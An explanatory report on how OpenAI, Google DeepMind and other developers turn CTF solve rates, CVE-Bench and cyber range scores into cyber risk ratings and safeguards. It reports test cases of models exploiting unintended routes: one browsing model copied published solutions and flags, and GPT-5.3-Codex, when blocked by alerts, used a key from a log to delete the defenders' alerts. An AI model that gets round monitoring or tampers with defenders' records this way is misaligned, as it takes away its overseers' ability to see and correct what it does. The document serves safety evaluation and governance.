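# How CTF Solve Rates Are Used to Decide Whether an AI Model Has Crossed a Cyber Risk Threshold

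## What are CTF solve rates and capability thresholds?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise in which the solver breaks into or analyses a deliberately vulnerable target to recover a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Security students and professionals have long competed on these challenges, and AI developers and government institutes now use them to test AI models as well. A model's solve rate is the share of challenges it solves under a stated counting rule.

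Developers use solve rates to help decide whether a model has become good enough at hacking to need stronger safeguards. The decision depends on whether the model has reached a capability threshold, which is a written description in the developer's safety policy of an ability that calls for those safeguards. Because the threshold isn't a percentage, someone has to judge whether a given solve rate shows that the model has the ability.

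### A challenge, and how a model attempts it

A CTF challenge might use a web shop for a fictional bakery. The designers put the shop on a small server, along with a text file that no customer should be able to open. The file holds one line, such as flag{rye-and-caraway-4471}. The designers also plant a mistake in the code that checks which customer is asking for which order. The solver receives the shop's address and a sentence or two of description, but no hint about the mistake. The solver has to explore the shop, notice that the check misbehaves, work out how to use it to reach the file, and read the line. The line is too hard to guess, so a solver who submits it has almost certainly either broken in or seen the answer somewhere.

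The bakery is a web challenge. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses five categories in its tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes (a system card is the report that a developer publishes on how it tested a model):

- Web: the flag sits on a machine that runs vulnerable software, and the solver must exploit that software over the network.
- Reverse engineering: the solver receives a program and must take it apart to find the weakness that leads to the flag.
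- Binary exploitation: the solver must find inputs that make a running program misbehave and give up the flag.
- Cryptography: the solver receives an encrypted flag, or faces a remote system that guards the flag with cryptography.
- Miscellaneous: everything else, from general problem-solving to advanced security techniques.

A language model only produces text, so testers have to give it a way to act. OpenAI uses a harness, a program that connects the model to a Linux machine with common hacking tools and no graphical display. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on the machine and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This continues until the model produces the flag or runs out of allotted time or steps. The machine is part of an isolated environment, so that the attack stays inside the exercise. A large part of the format's appeal is that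 a script can compare the submitted string with the correct one, so no human has to grade it.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a challenge. Models behave somewhat randomly and may fail a challenge five times, then solve it on the sixth, so testers run many rollouts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI ran 16 rollouts per challenge and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, averaged over the challenges.

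The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, time and computing power that testers give a model to get its best performance. Irregular, a security lab that tested the same model for OpenAI, allowed it up to 1,000 turns per challenge. A tester who stopped after 50 would presumably have recorded a lower score. A model that refuses to hack anything will also score near zero, however capable it is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best harness available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

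### Difficulty tiers

Solving 60% of a set of beginners' exercises takes much less skill than solving 60% of a set from elite competitions, so testers group challenges into difficulty tiers by the human skill each one seems to need. OpenAI has three tiers: high school, collegiate and professional. Its in-house cybersecurity expert sorted the challenges by hand, judging what knowledge and skill each one required. In the upper two tiers, the solution must also chain together at least two exploitation steps, and pasting in a textbook example must not be enough. OpenAI used to report all three tiers, but by March 2026 it reported only the professional one, citing more capable models and its own work on more rigorous tests.

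The tier names come from human education, but what is hard for a person is not necessarily hard for a model. Irregular's results are weak evidence of this. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved all 5 of the challenges that Irregular had labelled hard but only 14 of the 17 it had labelled medium, though with numbers that small the difference could easily be chance. A tier is an expert's estimate of how hard a challenge is for people. Anyone who reads "professional" as a measure of danger assumes both that the challenges were sorted correctly and that a model with a professional's score has a professional's other abilities.

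### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, describes what these frameworks have in common. The developer names the risks it worries about, sets thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny or safeguards, tests whether its models have reached those thresholds, and adds safeguards when they have. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

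Developers first wrote these documents voluntarily, and legislators have since begun to require similar ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still bases its decisions about severe risks on the Preparedness Framework.

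The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes several kinds of threshold, each with a drawback. A developer can set a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but a model that took more computing power is not always more dangerous. It can set a limit on the risk itself, as a probability or severity of harm. This is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. It can also describe a harmful outcome and ask how far a model would help bring it about, though realistic scenarios are hard to write and harder to test. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to danger than computing power is.

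The Forum collected the cyber thresholds of six members as they stood in January 2026. The table paraphrases them and quotes the most important words. In the table, uplift means how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Developer | Level | What a model at this level can do | Wording as of |
|---|---|---|---|
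| Amazon | Single level | Give a "moderately skilled" attacker, with about an undergraduate's training, "material uplift" in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Single level | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated and destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day exploits, complex malware or large, stealthy intrusions | January 2026 |
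| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | April 2026 |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network with "best-practice" protection, automatically and from start to finish | January 2026 |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automatically find critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and exploit them reliably before defenders can patch | January 2026 |
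| Meta | Cyber 3 | Cause "widespread economic damage" through long-form fraud and scams at scale | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Low | Gather public information about threats, without being able to "meaningfully" plan or carry out an attack | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Medium | Help a low-skilled attacker with simple spoofing, phishing or social engineering by automating parts of the work | January 2026 |
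| Microsoft | High | Give a low-to-medium skilled attacker "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Critical | Give a low-skilled attacker "meaningful uplift" in exploiting major flaws, or let a well-resourced expert carry out novel strategies against "hardened targets" | January 2026 |
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws | March 2026 |
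| OpenAI | Critical | Find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened" critical systems without human help, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | September 2026 |

The later dates come from later documents that use the same wording. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, keeps the Google DeepMind entry unchanged. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats the High definition, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, applies the Critical definition. OpenAI's wording may change, since the company had announced two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further.

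Most of the table concerns two kinds of model: one that lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and one that carries out an attack from beginning to end by itself. The Frontier Model Forum sees this as an emerging consensus. It also notes that the frameworks mostly leave aside what highly skilled, well-resourced groups could do with a model, although such groups may be able to cause the greatest harm.

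None of the table's entries defines a threshold as a percentage of challenges solved. They use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which the Forum says have no agreed meaning, so each developer must judge for itself how much uplift is too much. "Hardened" is also unclear, because the industry has not settled what counts as best practice in security. Microsoft uses "meaningful uplift" at both High and Critical, and the attackers described at the two levels overlap in skill, so a tester with a solve rate would struggle to say which level a model had reached. Meta's Cyber 1 is the closest to a threshold that could be checked directly, since an engineer could build a fully patched corporate network and see whether a model gets through it.

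Amazon and Google measure uplift against different baselines. Amazon compares the model with other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline rises as public tools improve. Google compares it with a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore provide a large uplift by Google's definition and a small one by Amazon's. A CTF run includes no such comparison because the model works alone.

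Vague thresholds have practical advantages, even if evasion explains some of the vagueness. A threshold tied to a specific test would become useless once models had mastered the test or its solutions had leaked into training data. An attack that is advanced this year may also be routine in two years. A threshold described in words still applies after those changes, but somebody must interpret it each time, and two developers can reach different conclusions from similar results.

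### From score to safeguard

A developer assembles a set of challenges, scores the model on it, compares the score with a cutoff, judges whether the model has reached the capability threshold, and puts safeguards in place if it has or might have. Only the comparison with the cutoff is purely mechanical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer fixes a cutoff of 80 percent in advance and then runs 50 professional-tier challenges. If the model solves 41, its score is 82 percent, which exceeds the cutoff.

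People make several judgments before the first challenge runs. They first decide which models need testing. OpenAI covers every frontier model it plans to release, along with major agents and updates with unexpectedly large gains, and leaves doubtful cases to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. People also choose the challenges, sort them into tiers, and set the budget, the tools and the rule for counting solves. Any of these last three choices can change whether the score reaches the cutoff.

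The cutoff is the score at which a developer treats a threshold as possibly reached. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", set beforehand, in its framework and "canary thresholds" in its 2026 system card. Google uses "alert thresholds", which can draw on expert assessments as well as test scores. It sets them early to leave a safety buffer before a model reaches the actual capability level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to that level. If it is still far off and they find the risk acceptable, they may move the alert threshold.

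A model that crosses a cutoff has not necessarily reached a threshold. OpenAI puts the scores from automated tests into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, and sends the report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below their cutoffs, it can find that the model has not crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a deep dive, which may include attacks on the problem by human experts, consultations or an outside evaluation. OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence. The finding does not require certainty, so the company treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High because it could not rule that level out.

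Solve rates are only part of this evidence. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several tests and says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. It lists abilities that would strongly suggest a model has crossed a threshold, including planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, moving through a network after a first break-in, and attacking a hardened target unaided. CTF challenges mainly test whether a model can find and exploit flaws. OpenAI uses a cyber range, an emulated computer network, to test whether a model can carry out longer, multi-step attacks.

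The last step is choosing safeguards, which OpenAI documents in a Safeguards Report, and this step also involves discretion. Under OpenAI's framework, a High cybersecurity rating requires tighter security around the model, protections against misuse before release, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical rating requires safeguards while the model is still in development. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the planned measures reduce the risk enough. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that OpenAI announces it and stays more protective than the competitor. Two models with identical solve rates could therefore end up with different safeguards for reasons unrelated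 to the tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its first version of December 2023, created the Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The group makes recommendations, but leadership decides whether to release a model and how much remaining risk to accept, and it can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google describes its own arrangements less specifically, referring to "the appropriate governance function".

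The Safety Advisory Group gets evidence from OpenAI's preparedness team, whose existence is in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that it still exists. Independent experts have no fixed role in the process, but the group may ask for their opinion on the evidence and consider it along with its other inputs.

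## How did OpenAI move from tiered CTF scores to a High rating?

Between August 2024 and March 2026, OpenAI's models went from solving about 1% of professional-tier challenges to solving most of them, and OpenAI raised their cyber rating from Low to High. The solve rate rose most in autumn 2025, but OpenAI did not change the rating until February 2026, between two models that it described as equal on CTF challenges.

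The table lists the ratings in order. OpenAI reported scores for all three tiers at first and later only for the professional one. For the last three models, it plotted the scores in charts and described them by comparison with earlier models, so the table gives those comparisons. From deep research onwards, "12" means OpenAI ran 16 rollouts and reported pass@12.

| Model | Date | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Attempts allowed | Cyber rating |
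|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% | 10 | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% | 12 | Low |
| Deep research, without browsing | February 2025 | 82% | 55% | 47% | 12 | Medium |
| Deep research, with browsing | February 2025 | 92% | 91% | 70% | 12 | Medium |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | – | 27% | Not stated | Not High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | – | – | 76% | 12 | Not High |
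| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | – | – | Highest so far | 12 | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | – | – | Equal to GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | – | – | Close to GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | Treated as High |

### Low and Medium under the first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of cyber risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A Low model could help attackers only with non-programming work, such as translation, and could not meaningfully carry out any part of an attack itself. A Medium model made attackers more productive at tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network or staying undetected, for example by more than halving the time they needed. A High model could, without human intervention, either develop "high-value exploits against hardened targets" or carry out a whole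 operation once someone had supplied a detailed strategy.

OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and could release it only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower. High was therefore the lowest rating that could block a release. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

None of the definitions mentions CTF challenges. In a sample scorecard, OpenAI sketched a test that would measure how much ChatGPT's help raised people's scores in a hacking challenge. This would have suited the Medium definition, which is about how much an attacker gains. In practice, OpenAI had its models attempt the challenges alone, which is much easier to repeat for every new model.

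According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 challenges, allowing ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. The model solved 19% of the high school tier, none of the collegiate tier, and 1% of the professional tier, which can have been only one or two challenges. It often started sensibly and could correct mistakes in its own code, but it tended to persist with a failed strategy or miss the insight a challenge required. Sometimes it printed files so large that they filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Given these scores, the Safety Advisory Group recommended a Low rating.

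The next model, o1, was trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI gave it 12 attempts and up to 60 rounds of tool use, and it solved 46% of the high school challenges and 13% in each of the upper tiers. This was a larger budget than the previous model had, which may explain part of the improvement. An earlier preview version of o1 scored higher, at 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed this largely to better instruction following, a skill that has little to do with hacking. OpenAI judged that neither version had advanced real-world exploitation enough to count as Medium.

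The first Medium rating went to deep research, an agent that searches and reads the web to answer research questions. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers more than 100 challenges, which the model attempted with and without web access. OpenAI's preparedness team used "indicators" to link test results to possible risk levels. When a score reached or approached an indicator's threshold, the Safety Advisory Group examined the data further before settling on a rating. Deep research passed the Medium indicator but fell short of the High one in both settings.

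The scores with browsing greatly overstate the model's skill, because in many rollouts it had found a published solution to the challenge it was attempting, sometimes including the flag. OpenAI removed those rollouts and recalculated the success rate for single attempts. It fell from 29.6% to 17.7% in the professional tier, from 56.8% to 39% in the collegiate tier, and from 62.9% to 59.1% in the high school tier. After this correction, the difference between browsing and not browsing was within the margin of error, so browsing had helped mostly by supplying answers.

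When OpenAI compared the results with its High threshold, however, it left the contaminated rollouts in. This was the right choice for ruling out a danger, because a model that falls short even with its cheating counted in its favour would also fall short without it.

OpenAI called the result a meaningful advance but did not think the release posed a significant risk to the public. A CTF challenge is a single, well-defined task in which the solver knows a flaw exists, and OpenAI thought real operations required much more. It planned to expand its CTF library, write small exercises imitating particular attacker behaviours, and build a realistic cyber range. So it had already concluded that its main cyber test would not be enough to settle a High rating.

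### What the April 2025 framework changed

Two months later, OpenAI rewrote the framework. It removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in its decisions, and kept High and Critical. It described a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model with deep research's scores would no longer receive its own rating and would only be classed as not High.

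OpenAI also changed the definition of High. The 2023 version required high-value exploits against hardened targets, or a complete operation based on a strategy supplied by someone else. In the 2025 version, the targets need only be "reasonably" hardened, or the flaws "operationally relevant", which looks easier to meet as written. OpenAI loosened the Critical level in a similar way. The 2023 definition covered zero-day exploits across all software projects, while the 2025 definition covers those in many hardened critical systems.

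OpenAI's main worry at the High level is volume. It wrote that automation could multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A model that attacks at scale has to succeed routinely, but under pass@12 a challenge counts as solved even if the model fails eleven of its twelve attempts. A model can therefore score high and still be very unreliable.

OpenAI also changed how a High rating affects release. The 2023 rules required it to bring a model's risk down to Medium before releasing it. Under the 2025 rules, the capability rating stays at High, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately.

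The new framework also turned the earlier indicators into "indicative thresholds", preset cutoffs for automated tests. OpenAI wanted tests it could run on every release because it was now releasing improved models more often. The slower deep dives would periodically check that the automated tests were giving accurate results.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives an indicative threshold of 36.4% for one set of biology questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had 12 scientists with doctorates take the test and used the 80th percentile score as the threshold, so readers can see what the number means and disagree with it. For professional CTFs, OpenAI wrote in the same document that the model had not reached the indicative threshold, but gave neither a figure nor a human comparison.

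In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, its first models under the new framework. OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found that neither model reached High in any category. OpenAI introduced the promised cyber range with o3, starting with two scenarios and expanding to five by August. In July, it also rebuilt its CTF set by adding newer challenges, balancing the types across difficulty levels, and dropping tasks that were trivial or failed to test meaningful skills.

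### Why 76% did not lead to a High rating

*OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that OpenAI's CTF score then rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The article does not name a tier, but these are probably professional-tier scores, since OpenAI was reporting only that tier by November. GPT-5's 27% looks oddly low compared with the 47% that deep research had scored without browsing in February. The rebuilt challenge set is the most likely explanation, and it means that scores from before and after July 2025 can't be compared directly.

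Much of the rise came from the model's ability to keep working on a task for longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained in compaction, a way of carrying work over from one context window to the next. Hacking takes a lot of trial and error, and the commands involved print long logs that soon fill a window. GPT-4o had lost attempts this way. OpenAI let the new model use up to ten windows in the tests, so it could pursue a long attack without losing track. This is a real capability because it would also help an attacker, even though the model hasn't learned new ways to break into systems.

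OpenAI nevertheless decided that the model was not High. It described the model's CTF score, 76% on professional challenges, as strong but below the threshold for potentially High capability.

The model also fell short on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in free and open-source web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges. It gave the model a general description of the task but not a description of the flaw or the source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside. OpenAI's experts considered these flaws relatively straightforward, and OpenAI scored single attempts (pass@1) to measure how consistently the model would find them.

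OpenAI again found the performance strong but insufficient. It argued that a pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones, was incompatible with the large-scale operations that define High. This argument is more persuasive for a long intrusion into a defended network, where one clumsy step can alert the defenders, than for phishing or opportunistic ransomware, which criminals already run at huge scale even though most attempts fail. OpenAI classes those campaigns as conventional abuse, separate from the severe harm that its framework addresses.

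On the cyber range, the model did better than any earlier model. It passed six of the eight scenarios OpenAI scored and partly solved a seventh. It failed the eighth, which required gaining higher privileges on a captured machine over an unreliable connection. In outside tests by Irregular, the model solved none of the hard challenges, which was also evidence against a High rating.

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed all this and recommended against a High classification. It also asked OpenAI's leadership to make the cyber tests harder, speed up investment in safeguards, and make sure outside testers were getting the most out of the models. It further recommended that OpenAI consider whether there were ways to cause severe cyber harm besides the two in its definition of High. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future, and three weeks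 later it issued a public warning to the same effect. Axios reported the warning in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

### Three skills and a test for each

The November decision rested on a scheme that OpenAI has kept for the models since. OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm through either of the two routes in its definition of High: automated operations, or the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws. It concluded that every one of them had required three skills, and it paired each skill with a test:

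- Discovering advanced, operationally relevant exploits. The test is the professional CTF set.
- Automating an attack from beginning to end in pursuit of a goal. The test is the Cyber Range, in which the model receives an abstract objective, makes a plan, and links several weaknesses together to reach the objective. A scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials.
- Operating consistently, so that an attacker can increase the damage or avoid discovery. The test is CVE-Bench.

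OpenAI did not list the incidents alongside this conclusion, so outsiders cannot check whether every incident required all three skills. CVE-Bench is also a limited measure of consistency because it tests only web application flaws that experts find fairly easy. A model that is consistent on those could still be erratic in a difficult intrusion.

OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in each test. CTF challenges have attack paths that their designers set in advance, and they test technical skills without the planning and deception that a real campaign involves. CVE-Bench leaves out operating-system flaws, which matter more to serious attackers than most web flaws do. The Cyber Range is more realistic, but the version described in these cards had no active defenders, and its networks lacked the clutter of real ones, which made the right path easier to find.

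Because of these weaknesses, OpenAI treats excellent results on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High capability. If a model misses the threshold on any test, OpenAI has grounds to conclude that it lacks a skill that severe attacks require, and can rule High out. Passing all three tests doesn't establish a High capability, because the model may still be unable to attack a hardened target at scale.

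Ruling a model out in this way works only if the threshold is low enough. If a model could already cause severe harm with a professional CTF score of 70%, a threshold above 76% would have wrongly cleared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI has some protection against this because the Safety Advisory Group also considers other evidence and can ask for more.

### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI called them canary thresholds in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level. It applied the High safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule that level out.

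Public accounts were less cautious. Fortune (2026) quoted a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. The system card supports only the weaker claim that the model might be High and that OpenAI would treat it as High. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, confirms that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first High model. Some secondary accounts instead name GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI also assessed as High.

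The strongest new evidence came from the Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios. OpenAI also read the rollouts to see how the model had succeeded and described three cases in detail.

In a cyber range scenario called Binary Exploitation, a server inside the network was running a modified program. The model had to notice this, find a copy of the program elsewhere on the network, reverse-engineer it, and use what it learned to take control of the server. In a CTF challenge of this kind, the solver gets the program along with instructions to reverse-engineer it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved the range version without being told the exact memory addresses needed for the exploit, while earlier models had solved it only when OpenAI provided them.

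Another scenario, Medium Command and Control, was simple in concept but awkward to carry out. The model controlled a captured machine through a connection that kept failing, and had to test which channels worked, wait, and try again. This was the scenario GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to manage the connection reliably enough to finish.

The third case, Firewall Evasion, depended on a flaw from 2025. OpenAI designed the scenario assuming the model could look the flaw up online, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without browsing, by probing the service until it found the flaw. This is close to discovering "operationally relevant" flaws, as OpenAI's definition describes, although this one was already publicly known.

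The model also found two routes that OpenAI had not intended. In a scenario about avoiding detection, it set off so many alerts that the exercise blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the defenders' alerts, deleted the alerts, and retrieved the flag. In a scenario about faulty encryption, it intercepted messages from a logging service and recovered the password from them without having to break the encryption. After OpenAI closed both gaps, the model solved the encryption scenario as intended but failed the one about detection.

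These unplanned successes can count for or against the High rating. They came from mistakes in the test environment, so they are weak evidence of the skills the scenarios were meant to measure. But real networks contain similar mistakes, and attackers look for them. OpenAI took this view and called the behaviour realistic, though unintended, tradecraft.

Some evidence also pointed against High capability. The model failed the two hardest scenarios on defence evasion and network infrastructure, and it solved nothing in Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks. If OpenAI had required proof of High capability before acting, it could have cited these failures as a reason not to act. Under the standard it used, the failures would have had to show that the model was not High, and they did not.

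OpenAI's safeguards began with training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. An automated system monitors prompts, tool use, and outputs for signs of dangerous activity. OpenAI also tracks each account's behaviour over time and can refer accounts to human experts. Users who often use the riskier functions must verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI redirects some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber abilities.

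The Safety Advisory Group found that these measures reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. OpenAI had spent months preparing the measures, as its framework requires when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. A precautionary rating is easier to give when the precautions are ready. The new restrictions will still affect some security professionals, because they use the same techniques as attackers, but OpenAI expected the measures to affect only a very small part of its traffic.

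### Two models with the same CTF result

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex, released seven weeks before GPT-5.3-Codex, as the strongest model so far on professional CTFs. OpenAI later wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex matched it there. The two models differed on the other tests, which explains their different ratings. The table also includes GPT-5.4 Thinking, released a month after GPT-5.3-Codex.

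| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Highest so far | Equal to GPT-5.2-Codex | Close to GPT-5.3-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% | Below GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | 53% | 80% | 73% |
| Decision | Not High | Treated as High | Treated as High |

If GPT-5.3-Codex passed the CTF threshold and GPT-5.2-Codex had the same score, then GPT-5.2-Codex must have passed too, unless OpenAI moved the threshold in between. The CTF score therefore did not change the decision. It had mattered in November, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of the threshold, but by December it no longer gave OpenAI a reason to rule out a High rating.

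A report in The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, seems to contradict this. It lists CTF scores of 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which would be a clear improvement. These figures probably come from a different set of challenges or different test settings, because 67.4% is lower than the 76% reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI ranked GPT-5.2-Codex above that model on its professional set. Even if the figures were right for the professional set, OpenAI gave a reason other than CTF scores for not rating GPT-5.2-Codex High.

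OpenAI wrote in December that GPT-5.2-Codex's result on CVE-Bench was strong but did not reach the threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group and leadership agreed that the model lacked the consistency needed for High. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed with a score 3 percentage points higher. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 runs, so the gap is about three runs. OpenAI described the two models as performing comparably, but it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex's slightly lower error rate as a possible sign of High capability.

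Three runs are very little basis for changing a rating. If OpenAI repeated the test, chance might well reverse the order of the two models. Any fixed threshold can be useful even though it will sometimes separate models that are nearly the same. But a reader who saw only the CVE-Bench scores would have trouble explaining why OpenAI restricted one model and not the other.

The Cyber Range gives a better explanation, since GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex only 8. Even that 8 overstates the older model's ability, because it solved one scenario by a route that OpenAI had not intended and later closed. But OpenAI did not yet have this comparison in December, when it scored GPT-5.2-Codex at 72.7% on 11 scenarios. The model's score fell to 53% only when OpenAI added four harder scenarios, all of which it failed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 81.8% on the original 11, and OpenAI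 had not rated that model High either.

The range results therefore justify treating the two models differently, and more convincingly than CVE-Bench does, but they were not the reason OpenAI gave when it decided on GPT-5.2-Codex. The February decision also drew on what the company learned from reading the rollouts, which solve rates don't measure. The successes in Binary Exploitation and Medium Command and Control showed abilities that GPT-5.2-Codex had not shown in the same scenarios.

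### GPT-5.4 Thinking

In March 2026, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first of its general-purpose models to receive them. OpenAI called the model's cyber range performance a step down from GPT-5.3-Codex. It passed 11 of the 15 scenarios and failed Firewall Evasion, which GPT-5.3-Codex had solved. It also scored lower on CVE-Bench, but it still met all three canary thresholds, and OpenAI applied the same reasoning as in February.

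A model can therefore be rated High without setting a record or even matching the last model that OpenAI treated as High. If OpenAI kept its unpublished thresholds unchanged between February and March, the Cyber Range threshold is at most 73%, and the CVE-Bench threshold is above GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% but below GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%.

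## How do Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers decide?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Amazon also test their models on CTF challenges, but none of them uses OpenAI's rule, which sets a threshold for each of three tests. Google DeepMind treats a high solve rate as a warning, then uses harder tests and expert judgment to decide whether the model has crossed the cyber risk threshold. Amazon runs a public CTF benchmark first, but bases its finding mostly on what its testers can do with the model on practice networks. Anthropic has relied more on expert investigation than on a preset score.

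### Google DeepMind's levels

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. Its staff define each one by working out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an assessment of developers' testing, lists two CCLs for cyber, one for autonomous attacks and one for uplift to attackers. Only the uplift level remains in version 3.1 of Google's framework.

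Google sets its alert threshold below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) because models may improve between assessments. It assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It reassesses later versions only if they have improved enough to undermine its earlier conclusion, so a version could reach the CCL without a full assessment. In a hypothetical case where a model would reach the CCL at 90% on some test and scores usually rise by 20 points between assessments, the alert threshold should be no higher than 70%. If models start improving faster, Google can lower the threshold or test more often.

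Google assessed Gemini 2.5 under version 2.0 of its framework, which tied the alert threshold to a set of tests. Under version 3.1, Google can also consider expert opinion and other information. This makes the threshold harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check, since it may no longer correspond to any particular score.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs, for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, a TCL has its own risk assessment and safeguards, while an alert threshold only warns that a model may be approaching a CCL. Google set one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight.

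Google set no TCLs for cyber. A model that helped criminals do significant but not severe damage would not reach any formal cyber level, although Google's ordinary rules against misuse would still apply. This omission is strange, because much real cybercrime does damage on that scale. Google has said it may add more TCLs as it comes to understand the risks better.

When a model reaches the cyber CCL, Google has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model externally. Its options include monitoring, account moderation and identity checks. Google tests whether attackers can get around these safeguards and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. It also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google decided against recommending tighter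 security for this level, partly because defenders can use AI to automate their own work.

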